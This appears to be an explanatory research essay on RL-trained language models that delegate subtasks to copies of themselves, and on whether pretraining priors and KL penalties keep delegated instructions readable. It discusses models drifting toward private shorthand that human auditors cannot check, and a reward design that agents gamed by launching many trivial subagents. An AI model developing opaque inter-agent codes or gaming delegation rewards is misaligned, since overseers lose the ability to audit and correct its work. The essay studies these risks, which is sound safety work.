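# Pretrained language priors as a constraint on learned task decomposition

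## Learned delegation and the starting policy: the background

A large language model is a program that produces text. Engineers can train one to split a task into parts and hand each part to a subagent, which is another running copy of the same model. The set of parts is the task's decomposition, and delegation is writing a part, handing it over and using the result. The training method discussed here is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes outputs more likely when they earn reward.

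Researchers used RL to learn task decompositions long before language models existed, mostly for simulated mazes, robots and video games. People often couldn't interpret the resulting subtasks. Some researchers expect language models to avoid this problem, because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing already describes subtasks in human words before it receives any reward. Others expect the model to gradually lose those descriptions as it is trained on reward.

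### Reinforcement learning

In RL an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes a state (the position of the pieces, say), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it acts: a probability for each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, the value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

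$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s\right],$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. It tries things, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next word or word fragment. Often the only reward comes at the end, when a program compares the final answer with a known correct one. This is a verifiable reward, meaning that it depends only on a checkable outcome. The text the model writes before the answer affects the reward only by influencing that answer.

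### Managers, workers and options

Long tasks are hard for plain RL. If an agent takes thousands of small actions before its first reward, the algorithm has little information about which of them helped. Hierarchical RL divides the work between one level that sets subgoals and another that carries them out. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), a survey of the field, lists the hoped-for gains as better exploration, easier credit assignment, and skills that the agent can reuse on new tasks.

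*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a DeepMind system that plays Atari video games using two neural networks, a Manager and a Worker. The Manager encodes the screen as a point in an abstract space and outputs a goal, which is a direction in that space. The Worker presses the buttons and earns extra reward based on how closely the encoded state moves in that direction over the next ten steps. The Manager learns only from the game's own reward.

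Another influential formalism is the options framework of Sutton and colleagues. An option is a learned or hand-built sub-behaviour with three components: the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. Their example, open-the-door, can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for, grasp and turn the knob, and it stops once the door is open. A higher-level policy picks an option and, when it stops, picks another. Single actions also count as options, each lasting exactly one step.

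### What went wrong

A goal in the Manager-and-Worker system is a row of numbers. Vezhnevets and colleagues noted that if they trained both networks as one, with the learning signal flowing from the Worker's actions back into the Manager, the goals would lose "any semantic meaning" and become mere internal variables. Separate training gave each goal a definite meaning, but in a space the network had invented, so a person could recover that meaning only by investigating afterwards. For the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers looked up which later frame best matched each goal and found that the matches clustered at a few waypoints a human player would recognise. The subgoals of classical systems were therefore sometimes readable after the fact, though nothing in the training required them to be.

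Options had a different trouble: they shrank. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn an option's policy and its stopping rule directly from the task's reward, with no subgoals supplied by hand. The update for the stopping rule depends on the quantity

$$A(s,\omega) = Q(s,\omega) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,\omega)$ is the expected return from continuing option $\omega$ and $V(s)$ the expected return from choosing afresh. When $A$ is negative, training raises the probability of stopping. Now suppose the higher level always picks the best option. Then $V(s)$ equals the largest of the $Q$ values, so $A$ can be zero or negative but never positive, and training can push the stopping probability up but never down. Bacon and colleagues name the underlying reason: single actions are in theory enough to solve any such task, so a long option has no extra return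 to offer. They added a small constant, 0.01, to $A$ to stretch the options back out.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, reinterpreted that constant as the cost of making a decision, or deliberation cost. Each switch incurs a cost of $\eta$. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at every step, its average cost per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$, so longer options have a lower average cost. Without this cost, the stopping probability in their Atari experiments rose quickly to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. With it, an agent playing the maze game *Amidar* kept one option for long stretches and switched at intersections. The best value of $\eta$ varied, though. On the game *Hero*, one version of the method scored 20,100 with a cost of 0.02 and 13,490 with a cost of 0.03.

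Vezhnevets and colleagues note that when options are learned end to end, the agent tends either to switch constantly or to use one option for the whole task. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) were still working on this problem in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*. They say a fixed switching cost fails to prevent constant switching if it is too low and keeps the agent from changing course when it should if it is too high, while a cost that falls with an option's duration can let one prolonged option dominate. They instead tie the cost to how much better the current option is than its best alternative. On a ball-and-maze task in which the goal moves, this gave a 52% success rate over the first ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed cost.

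These repairs affect how long an option lasts, but they don't ensure that it corresponds to anything a person would name. Some options did. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, Bacon and colleagues used only two options and found that one specialised in going up and the other in going down. But in 2017 Harb and colleagues described what makes a set of options good as an open problem, and in 2025 Klissarov and colleagues still found it unclear what counts as good structure.

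### Delegation in words

When a language model delegates, it passes text instead of the vector that the Manager passed. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026), which presents an RL method for training models to delegate, describes a typical arrangement. Suppose the task is a question about a transcript too long for the model to read at once.

1. The parent model receives the question. The transcript sits in a variable that the parent can handle by writing short Python programs.
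2. The parent cuts the transcript into chunks. For each chunk it calls a function named `launch_subagent`, passing the chunk and a goal in English, such as "list every spell cast in this passage".
3. Each call starts a fresh copy of the model. The subagent works on its chunk, delegates further if it needs to, and returns an answer.
4. The parent collects the answers, combines them and replies to the original question.

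A subagent does not inherit the parent's history. Its only information about the purpose of its work comes from the parent's message, so the wording matters a great deal. But the message need not be prose. In a crafting game that Gandhi and colleagues also used, the parent delegates by sending a list of items and quantities.

Earlier work had already used language for subgoals. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people solve tasks in a simulated 3-D world, with one person typing instructions and the other carrying them out. They trained a low-level agent to imitate the people who followed instructions, then froze it. A high-level agent learned to issue instructions, partly by imitating the people who typed them and partly from reward. Its commands stayed meaningful, which the researchers attribute to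 the frozen low-level agent, since the two levels could not develop a private code if only one of them was learning. A model that delegates to copies of itself can lack this safeguard. If training updates the model as both writer and reader of instructions, the meaning of a phrase can shift in both roles at once.

### Two splits, one reward

Suppose a firm wants the total of last year's payments, and its ledger looks like this:

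| Office | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| London | 120 | 180 |
| Paris | 140 | 60 |

A model could delegate by office and get back 300 and 200, or by half-year and get back 260 and 240. Either way, it answers 500 and receives a verifiable reward of 1. It could also group London's first half with Paris's second half under the label "kestrel" and put the rest under "blue". If its subagents had learned to interpret those labels correctly, they would return 180 and 320, and the reward would again be 1.

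Sutton and colleagues show that, in the options framework, any policy over options determines an ordinary policy over single actions, which they call the flat policy. They define the value of a hierarchy as the value of its flat policy, so two hierarchies that produce the same behaviour have the same value, even if they divide that behaviour into different options.

Something other than reward has to break such a tie, probably the model's initial habits. If the model starts out splitting by office nine times in ten and every split succeeds, no split does better than expected, so training doesn't systematically change the proportions. They can still shift by chance, because training uses a limited sample of attempts. Real tasks are seldom so balanced. Subagents may misread one kind of instruction more often than another, or the designers may penalise length or time. Reward may then favour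 clear instructions, or terse ones that only the model's own copies can follow.

### The starting policy and KL divergence

The model's habits before RL are its starting policy, or prior. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text, shapes these habits most. Given any prompt, the starting policy assigns a probability to every text the model might write, so "split by office" and "kestrel" each have a probability before the model receives any reward.

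To say how far training has moved a model from this point, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a model with only two ways to phrase a subtask, plain English and a private code. The starting policy $Q$ gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After RL the trained policy $P$ gives them 0.5 each. Then

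$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 \text{ nats}.$$

Reversing the order gives a different value, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$ at about 0.368 nats. The divergence also depends on which way training moves the model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ would be $\ln(1/0.9)$, about 0.105 nats, if training had moved the model entirely into plain English, and $\ln(1/0.1)$, about 2.303 nats, if it had moved the model entirely into code. A KL penalty, which subtracts from reward in proportion to this divergence, can therefore distinguish between two phrasings that earn the same reward. It does this only by how probable each phrasing was at the start, because the formula uses probabilities and doesn't take meaning into account.

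### Why readable subtasks matter

Klissarov and colleagues use the example of a robot to make the case for oversight. People find the forces at its joints very hard to interpret, but they can follow and correct its behaviour when it is expressed as a sequence of skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor". They add that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret this way.

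In the ledger example, opaque pieces make the work harder for a person to check. An auditor who sees "add up the London payments: 300" can check that line against the London entries without redoing the whole sum, and can find out which subagent erred if the total is wrong. An auditor who sees "Kestrel: 180" can do neither, even if the figure is correct. Readable instructions are not sufficient, since a subagent may do something other than what it was asked, but a person cannot check a piece of work without understanding what it was supposed to be.

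Whether trained delegation can still be checked that way depends on three claims. The first two together suggest that it can. The third offers a competing account, though a penalty might work precisely because RL would otherwise make delegation harder to check.

1. Pretraining supplies the meanings. A language model begins with subtasks that people can understand, which classical hierarchies did not.
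2. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can keep those meanings in place while the model learns from reward.
3. Heavy RL removes them, because reward pays for results and is indifferent to whether a person can read the steps.

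## The case that pretraining supplies the subtask meanings classical hierarchies lacked

The Manager and Worker networks started training with random weights, so the Manager's first goals had no learned meaning for the Worker. On one view, a pretrained starting policy is what classical hierarchical RL was missing.

Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) gives the general form of the argument. He writes that RL has three key components: the algorithm, the environment and the priors. For a long time researchers concentrated on the algorithm, but Yao thinks the missing piece was the priors. Massive language pretraining is one ingredient of what he calls a working recipe, along with scale and the idea of reasoning and acting.

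Yao explains why systems now solve tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues apply a similar idea to hierarchy. They describe classical methods as using fixed action abstractions or separate policies for the two levels. In their method, Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO), a single model writes the subtasks in natural language as it works. This alone does not establish that people will be able to read what the trained model delegates.

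### How a head start in language would work

Pretraining text includes recipes, project plans, worked solutions and emails in which someone asks a colleague for a figure. A model that has learned to predict such text assigns a high probability to "add up the London payments" and a tiny one to "kestrel". RL then works on what the model writes, since an instruction the model never writes during RL can't earn reward.

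This is a strong filter. Gandhi and colleagues trained on 16 tasks per step with 8 attempts at each, or 12,800 attempts over 100 steps. An instruction with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt would appear about 13 times, while one with a one-in-a-million chance would have only about a 1.3% chance of appearing at all.

A private label also has to work when it appears. The first time a parent writes "kestrel", its subagent has no information about which payments to add, so it probably returns the wrong total and the attempt fails. If the parent writes the label once in a thousand attempts, and the subagent interprets it correctly once in a thousand of those, the label succeeds once in a million attempts. A plain English request can succeed from the start of training. The Manager and Worker started without such a shared convention, so no code had an initial advantage over any other.

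This reasoning applies better to sudden jumps than to slow drift. "Add up the London payments" could shrink to "London total" and then to "LDN". Each change is likely enough to occur and clear enough to succeed, but after many of them an outsider might not understand the instructions.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, offer some theoretical support for the idea that RL benefits from a good set of actions to choose from. They study mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL, and argue that it works best when it identifies a compact set of useful actions from which RL can then choose quickly. But the result is about learning, and the actions in a compact set needn't be ones that people can understand.

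Earlier work by Ahuja and colleagues also supports this case, since their agents, trained on people's typed instructions, did better than hierarchical agents that had to find a space of subgoals from scratch. Kimi K2.5, a language model trained to delegate, shares their safeguard of keeping the instruction follower fixed, because its subagents stay at an older checkpoint while the parent learns. RAO lacks this safeguard because it updates one model in both roles.

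### How RAO rewards delegation

An attempt at a task in RAO produces a tree, with the original task at the root and a branch for every subagent. Gandhi and colleagues give each model instance in the tree its own reward,

$$R = s + \lambda\,\bar{s}_{\text{children}},$$

where $s$, between 0 and 1, is the instance's success at the task it received, and $\bar{s}_{\text{children}}$ is the average success of the subagents it launched directly. The second term is the delegation bonus, which is zero for an instance that launched none. Take $\lambda = 0.4$ and a parent that succeeds after launching five subagents, four of which succeed. Its reward is $1 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 1.32$.

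Training compares this reward with the average root reward from the other attempts at the same task. If that average is 0.5, a subagent that completed its subtask gets credit of $+0.5$, even if its parent then got the final answer wrong.

Subagents can also greatly outnumber parents, so the method gives each level of the tree equal total weight. In a batch with 10 root transcripts and 90 from subagents one level down, each root transcript counts 5 times and each subagent transcript about 0.56 times, so each level has a total weight of 50.

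In tests on a crafting game with 100 training steps, the version with both choices reached a success rate of 0.89. Rewarding every subagent according to the root's result instead lowered this to 0.79, dropping the level weights lowered it to 0.75, and doing both lowered it to 0.61. Much of the gain therefore came from rewarding each instance for its own task.

The setting of $\lambda$ is more direct evidence about the starting policy. Gandhi and colleagues set it to 0 for the crafting game because the model could already solve at least a few tasks by delegating before RL began. They also set it to 0 for web research, and used 0.4 only for long transcripts, to get delegation started. So on the crafting game at least, the model had some tendency to delegate before it was rewarded for delegating.

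### What the trained agents achieved

In TextCraft-Synth, the crafting game, the agent has ingredients and a list of recipes and must make a target item, often by making several intermediate items first. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medium tasks, whose recipe chains are 4 to 6 levels deep, and tested it on hard tasks, whose chains are 7 to 9 levels deep. The same model learned to answer DeepDive questions, which need a series of web searches. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to answer Oolong-Real questions about long transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games. For each benchmark, the researchers also used RL to train a single agent that could not delegate.

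| Benchmark | Single agent | Recursive agent | Seconds per task, single | Seconds per task, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 20% | 88% | 180.0 | 73.3 |
| Oolong-Real, average score | 0.203 | 0.320 | 12.6 | 175.4 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 13.3 | 233.0 |

The times cover only tasks on which both agents had some success.

The crafting result is the most convincing of the three. The single agent's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was large enough for every task, so memory was not the problem. Even with 25 tries at each hard task, counting any success, it reached only 48%. The DeepDive test had only 50 questions, and the gap of 20 correct answers to 12 might have been narrower with a different 50. On Oolong-Real, the single agent was handicapped because its context window during training was too small for any of the transcripts, and it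 learned to search for strings instead of reading.

Gandhi and colleagues also tried a much easier search task, finding one relevant message in an email inbox. The recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up.

Delegation matched the structure of the tasks. The crafting agent ran 83.9% of its subagent calls in parallel, which makes sense when two ingredients don't depend on each other. For DeepDive, where one answer leads to the next question, the figure was 1.6%. On hard crafting tasks the agents delegated up to ten levels deep, although training had capped the depth at six.

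Between about steps 40 and 80 of training on Oolong-Real, the recursive agent began printing the whole transcript into the root's context, which used up its window. It then went back to cutting the transcript into chunks and delegating them. Training could correct this behavior because printing the transcript lowered reward. It would not have corrected a change in wording that did not affect reward.

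The other failure came from a deliberate change to the bonus. In a trial on the crafting game, the researchers rewarded parents for the number of successful subagents instead of the proportion. The parent in the earlier example would then receive $1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.6$, and ten more trivial subtasks would add another 4, whereas the bonus under the proportional rule can never exceed 0.4. With the count rule, the agent launched many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed after step 40. A person could have read each of those requests easily even though there was no longer a reason to delegate them, so readable subtasks don't prove that a decomposition is sensible.

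### Where RAO's subtasks got their meaning

Parts of the set-up other than pretraining helped keep the subtasks in human terms, which weakens the support these results give the pretraining account.

In the crafting game, a parent lists items by names such as `m0_i2`, a program-generated code with no meaning in English. The recipes fix what the code refers to, and an exact check determines whether the subagent made that item. A parent can't gradually give `m0_i2` a private meaning, because a subagent that makes something else gets no credit. The 88% on hard tasks is therefore good evidence for trained delegation, but it provides little evidence about whether words keep their meanings.

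The other two benchmarks do use free text, but another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each subagent had succeeded, and it had to understand the request to do so. A parent that wrote "kestrel" would probably have confused the judge as well as the subagent. On DeepDive, the researchers instructed the judge to fail a subagent that passed nearly its whole task to another, even when the final answer was correct, and to credit delegation only when the subtasks were concrete and distinct. Under these rules, two decompositions with the same answer can receive different rewards, so the tie in the ledger example doesn't arise.

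The prompts also guided how the agent split tasks. For the crafting game, the researchers "highly recommended" delegating intermediate ingredients and advised splitting tasks into independent parts. For Oolong-Real, they gave a chunk size and forbade the agent to search by string matching. For DeepDive, they suggested finding sources and verifying facts as suitable subtasks. An agent that starts out splitting tasks in these ways may be following its instructions as much as its pretraining, although it needs pretraining to understand the instructions.

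Gandhi and colleagues don't seem to have used a KL penalty. They list their objective (a variant of a method called CISPO), learning rates, batch sizes and step limits, but no such penalty. The DeepDive run ended after 75 steps, and on Oolong-Real they trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, which restricts how the model can change. Training may have been too limited for the model to drift far, so these runs don't establish that subtasks stay readable without a penalty.

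### What the delegated messages look like after training

Messages written by trained models are better evidence than success rates, and *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) includes some. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees and what actions it can take. The paper's harness, the Recursive Language Model, handles a long document much as RAO handles a transcript.

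Their explanation of why this works is close to the pretraining account. A task may be far longer than anything in training, but every call within it can still look familiar, because the root reuses a program it has learned and each subagent receives a short question of a kind it could already answer. They call this property "locally in-distribution" and tested it by using RL on short tasks, then measuring performance on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They trained only on the root's output, not the subagents' replies. But the root and subagents shared the same weights, so this training could still change how a subagent interpreted a request.

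One of their examples comes from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model after about 100 training steps. The document is a list of general-knowledge questions, and the task is to work out whether more of them are about people than about things. The root proceeded as follows.

1. It printed the start of the document and found the six categories there, including "human being", "entity" and "location".
2. It extracted the questions and tried out a request on five of them. The request began "Classify each of the following questions into one of these categories" and gave a description and an example for each category.
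3. It split all 6,374 questions into 319 batches of up to 20 and sent each batch to a subagent with the same request.
4. It counted the labels that came back, 1,442 for "human being" and 568 for "entity".
5. It noticed that six questions had come back as "country", which was not a category. It ran a small check, counted those six as locations, and gave the correct answer.

A person could audit every step. During training, the same model had handled a list of 787 questions in almost the same way, with 41 subagent calls instead of 321. Zhang and colleagues also found that subagents were about as accurate at labelling questions on the long lists as on the short ones.

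The example is still only an illustration. The researchers say their printed examples are not a random sample, and the category names came from the document, so the root had little reason to invent its own. Their settings list a small KL coefficient, 0.001, but no reference model, so it is hard to tell whether anything was pulling the model back toward its starting policy.

This work does, though, address a question about prompts that RAO left open. The root normally received long instructions on how to plan and delegate, but these were evidently not essential. When Zhang and colleagues removed them and repeated the training, the results followed roughly the same trends on five of six benchmarks. On the sixth, the root learned a method that didn't carry over to longer documents. The root still received a shorter prompt that described the subagent function and suggested uses such as extraction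 and summarising.

### Familiar words, poor splits

Pretraining on human language doesn't guarantee that a model starts with a good way to break down tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on the same mixture of short tasks and tested them on eight harder benchmarks. The weaker, 30-billion-parameter model learned to delegate less, and the share of its runs with any subagent call fell from 49.5% to 35.8%. The stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, delegated in about as many runs as before, but its average number of calls rose from 87 to 214. The researchers conclude that what a model learns from RL depends heavily on its starting policy.

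That supports the pretraining account in one respect, since it shows that the starting policy influences what training produces, but it also shows that this influence can lead away from delegation. On LongReason, where a reasoning problem is scattered through a long irrelevant text, the weaker model's subagent calls fell from an average of 3.4 to almost none while its score rose from 44.6 to 74.9. Training had led the model to an approach that worked better for it than delegating.

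To get better decompositions, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a suitable program for each kind of task, then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on examples of the root following those programs. The fine-tuned model delegated in 97.4% of runs, and its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5. RL on similar practice tasks, without the programs as hints, reached 52.9. The better decompositions could be expressed in English and Python, but the model's own habits plus reward had not led to them.

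Explaining a split in words could not be enough either, since a model can understand an instruction to delegate and still carry it out badly. In another test, the model faced four tasks in a row and saw each one only after solving the previous one. The fine-tuned model solved all four in 55.2% of cases. Instructing it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy after each success lowered the rate to 47.2%. Further fine-tuning on examples of such handoffs raised it to 77.5%.

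A familiar procedure can also fail. Zhang and colleagues compared their harness with Pi, an ordinary coding-agent harness that can also call subagents. In one pair of Pi runs on the question-sorting benchmark, the root's text on the short and long versions had a similarity of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the short run scored full marks and the long run scored zero. The researchers say that Pi often learned habits that work only on short lists, such as reading a fixed portion of the data.

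Their mathematical account makes the distinction clear. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, they show that expected reward on new tasks is at least

$$R_{\max} - \epsilon_{\text{train}} - R_{\max}\,\epsilon_H - \epsilon_L.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the shortfall on the training tasks. The term $\epsilon_H$ limits how much the root's choice of program changes between old and new tasks, and $\epsilon_L$ limits how much the reward changes when the same program runs on new material. If $R_{\max} = 1$ and the three terms are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, the guarantee is 0.75. The Pi runs had a small $\epsilon_H$ and a very large $\epsilon_L$.

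This bound depends on how familiar the root's messages are to the model, and it does not require them to be in human language. A root that always wrote "kestrel" could satisfy it as well as one that wrote English, provided the subagents had learned what "kestrel" meant. A pretrained model starts out familiar with human writing, and further training can make it familiar with other things.

The tasks limit what either set of experiments can show about whether people would understand the subtasks. A crafting recipe lists its ingredients, a transcript runs in order, and DeepDive builds its questions by moving from fact to fact through a database. Each has an obvious way to divide it, so an agent that finds the efficient split will usually find a readable one. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their subtasks are mostly smaller versions of the parent task, while real work often requires different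 kinds of subtask, such as debugging or verification. They measured success, time, steps and tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured reward, the similarity of transcripts, and how accurately subagents did their part. Neither team reports asking people to read the delegated messages and work out what each subagent was supposed to do.

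## The case for holding training near the starting model with a KL penalty

Pretraining makes readable requests likely at first, but RL could still gradually reduce that advantage through small changes in wording. A KL penalty discourages such changes by lowering the reward for them. The optimal policy under the penalty has a simple formula, which can be used to calculate how much protection a given penalty offers.

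### The objective and its optimum

Let $d$ be a message in which a parent delegates a subtask. With a KL penalty, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi}[R(d)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0(d)$ is the probability that the starting policy writes $d$, and $\pi(d)$ is the probability that the model in training does. $R(d)$ is the average reward that follows $d$, assuming for now that the subagents don't change. The first term averages $R$ over the messages the model currently writes. The positive penalty coefficient $\beta$ converts nats of divergence into units of reward.

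In practice the training program can apply the penalty to each message separately, replacing $R(d)$ with $R(d) - \beta \ln(\pi(d)/\pi_0(d))$. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal, so the penalty is zero. If training has raised a phrase's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01, each use of it lowers the reward by $\beta \ln 10{,}000$, or about $9.2\beta$. Using a phrase that has become rarer since the start of training raises the reward slightly.

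*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out a short derivation of the best possible $\pi$. Differentiate $J$ with respect to each probability $\pi(d)$, adding a constant $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the optimum the derivative is zero:

$$R(d) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(d)}{\pi_0(d)} - \beta + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every message, reward minus charge must also be the same for every message. If one message had a higher net reward than the rest, the model could gain by writing it more often, and its charge would rise until the advantage was gone. Solving for $\pi(d)$ gives

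$$\pi^*(d) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(d)\, e^{R(d)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_0(d)\,e^{R(d)/\beta}$ over all messages. Each message keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For any two messages $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

### What a private shorthand would have to earn

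Suppose the starting policy writes "add up the London payments" with probability 0.2 and the private shorthand "kestrel" with probability 0.000001. The odds are 200,000 to 1 in favour of the clear request. If both earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the odds are the same at the optimum for any positive $\beta$, however small.

If the shorthand earns $\delta$ more than the clear request, the odds shrink by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. The two draw level when

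$$\delta = \beta \ln 200{,}000 \approx 12.2\,\beta.$$

The 12.2 is the difference between two KL divergences from the starting policy. A model that always wrote the clear request would have a divergence of $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.6 nats, and one that always wrote the shorthand would have a divergence of $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8 nats. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes $\beta$ as the parameter that sets the penalty for moving away from the reference distribution, so the penalty for always writing the shorthand is larger by $12.2\beta$.

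In the table, the clear request and the shorthand both earn 1, and every other message the model might write is assumed to fail and earn 0.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the clear request at the optimum | Probability of a failing message | Extra reward the shorthand needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | practically 0 | 0.12 |
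| 0.001 | above 0.9999 | practically 0 | 0.012 |

At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is so strong that the model still fails more often than it succeeds. At $\beta = 0.1$ the model learns the task almost perfectly, and the shorthand can't catch up because it would need a reward advantage of 1.22, while a reward that runs from 0 to 1 allows an advantage of at most 1.

At a KL coefficient of 0.01, the shorthand makes up for its penalty if subagents succeed with it about 12 percentage points more often, say 97% of the time instead of 85%. At 0.001, a gap of 1.2 points is enough. A modest length penalty is also enough at 0.001. If each word reduces the reward by 0.001, a shorthand that saves 15 words gains 0.015.

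The policy switches abruptly from the clear request to the shorthand as the shorthand's reward advantage grows. With $\beta = 0.01$, an advantage of 0.10 leaves the clear request ahead by 9 to 1, but an advantage of 0.15 puts the shorthand ahead by 16 to 1. The penalty therefore favours the starting policy when rewards are close, and $\beta$ determines how large a reward advantage is needed to override it.

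A model could arrive at many different codes, and the odds formula also applies to groups of messages. If a thousand codes, each with a starting probability of 0.000001, all worked equally well, their combined probability would be 0.001. The odds against them would be 200 to 1, and would become even at a reward advantage of $5.3\beta$. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how much probability the starting policy gives to all workable codes together, which can't be determined from a single example.

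### From melodies to language models

The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward while staying close to a given prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought it to neural networks that generate sequences. They first trained a network to predict the next note in a collection of melodies, then used RL to reward it for following rules of music theory. Plain RL would have overwritten what the network had learned from real music. To prevent that, they kept a frozen copy as the prior and maximised

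$$\mathbb{E}[r]/c - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $q$ is the network in training, $p$ is the frozen copy and $r$ is the reward. Multiplying through by $c$ gives the objective above, with $c$ in the place of $\beta$. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than those of the original network. Jaques and colleagues argued that the rules alone were an incomplete description of good music, and the prior could supply what the rules left out.

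Jaques later worked with another team on chatbots, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). The chatbots with KL control became more polite and cheerful, apparently because people had responded well to those traits, and their language stayed plausible.

The version that spread through language-model training came from OpenAI the same year. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. The reward came from a second model trained to predict which outputs people would prefer. They used the KL penalty to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy within the range of text on which the reward model's judgements were valid. In the story task, people judged only the style, and the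 researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Delegation under a verifiable reward resembles the story task in that last respect. The reward depends on whether the answer is right, so the KL penalty would have to constrain the wording. In the story task, however, when Ziegler and colleagues let the policy move further from the starting model, it earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

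### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes's rule, the rule for revising a prior belief in light of evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an actual instance of Bayes's rule. With $\beta = 1$, the argument is as follows.

1. Shift the rewards so that none is above zero. Then $e^{R(d)}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability.
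2. Treat it as the probability of some piece of evidence $O$, given that the text is $d$. For a reward that measures inoffensiveness, $O$ might be the event that the text is inoffensive.
3. Take the starting policy $\pi_0$ as the prior over texts.
4. By Bayes's rule, the probability of $d$ given $O$ is $\pi_0(d)\,e^{R(d)}$ divided by the overall probability of $O$.

The result is $\pi^*$, where $Z$ is the overall probability of $O$. The same holds for other values of $\beta$ if we first divide the reward by $\beta$.

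In these terms, the 200,000 to 1 in the example are prior odds. When the clear request and the shorthand earn the same reward, the evidence is equally probable under both, so the odds stay the same. The shorthand becomes the more probable of the two only if the evidence is more than 200,000 times as probable under it. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how strongly a difference in reward counts as evidence. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1.

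The same algebra gives another way to write the training objective:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to $\pi^*$. This way of approximating a posterior is called variational inference.

On this reading, the penalty is part of the target. Korbak and colleagues contrast it with plain reward maximisation, whose ideal solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They note that even a perfect reward function would not prevent this collapse. They also describe their account as preliminary and say it gives little guidance on choosing training settings. It explains how a given $\beta$ affects the odds, but people still have to decide how much reward to give up for a readable message.

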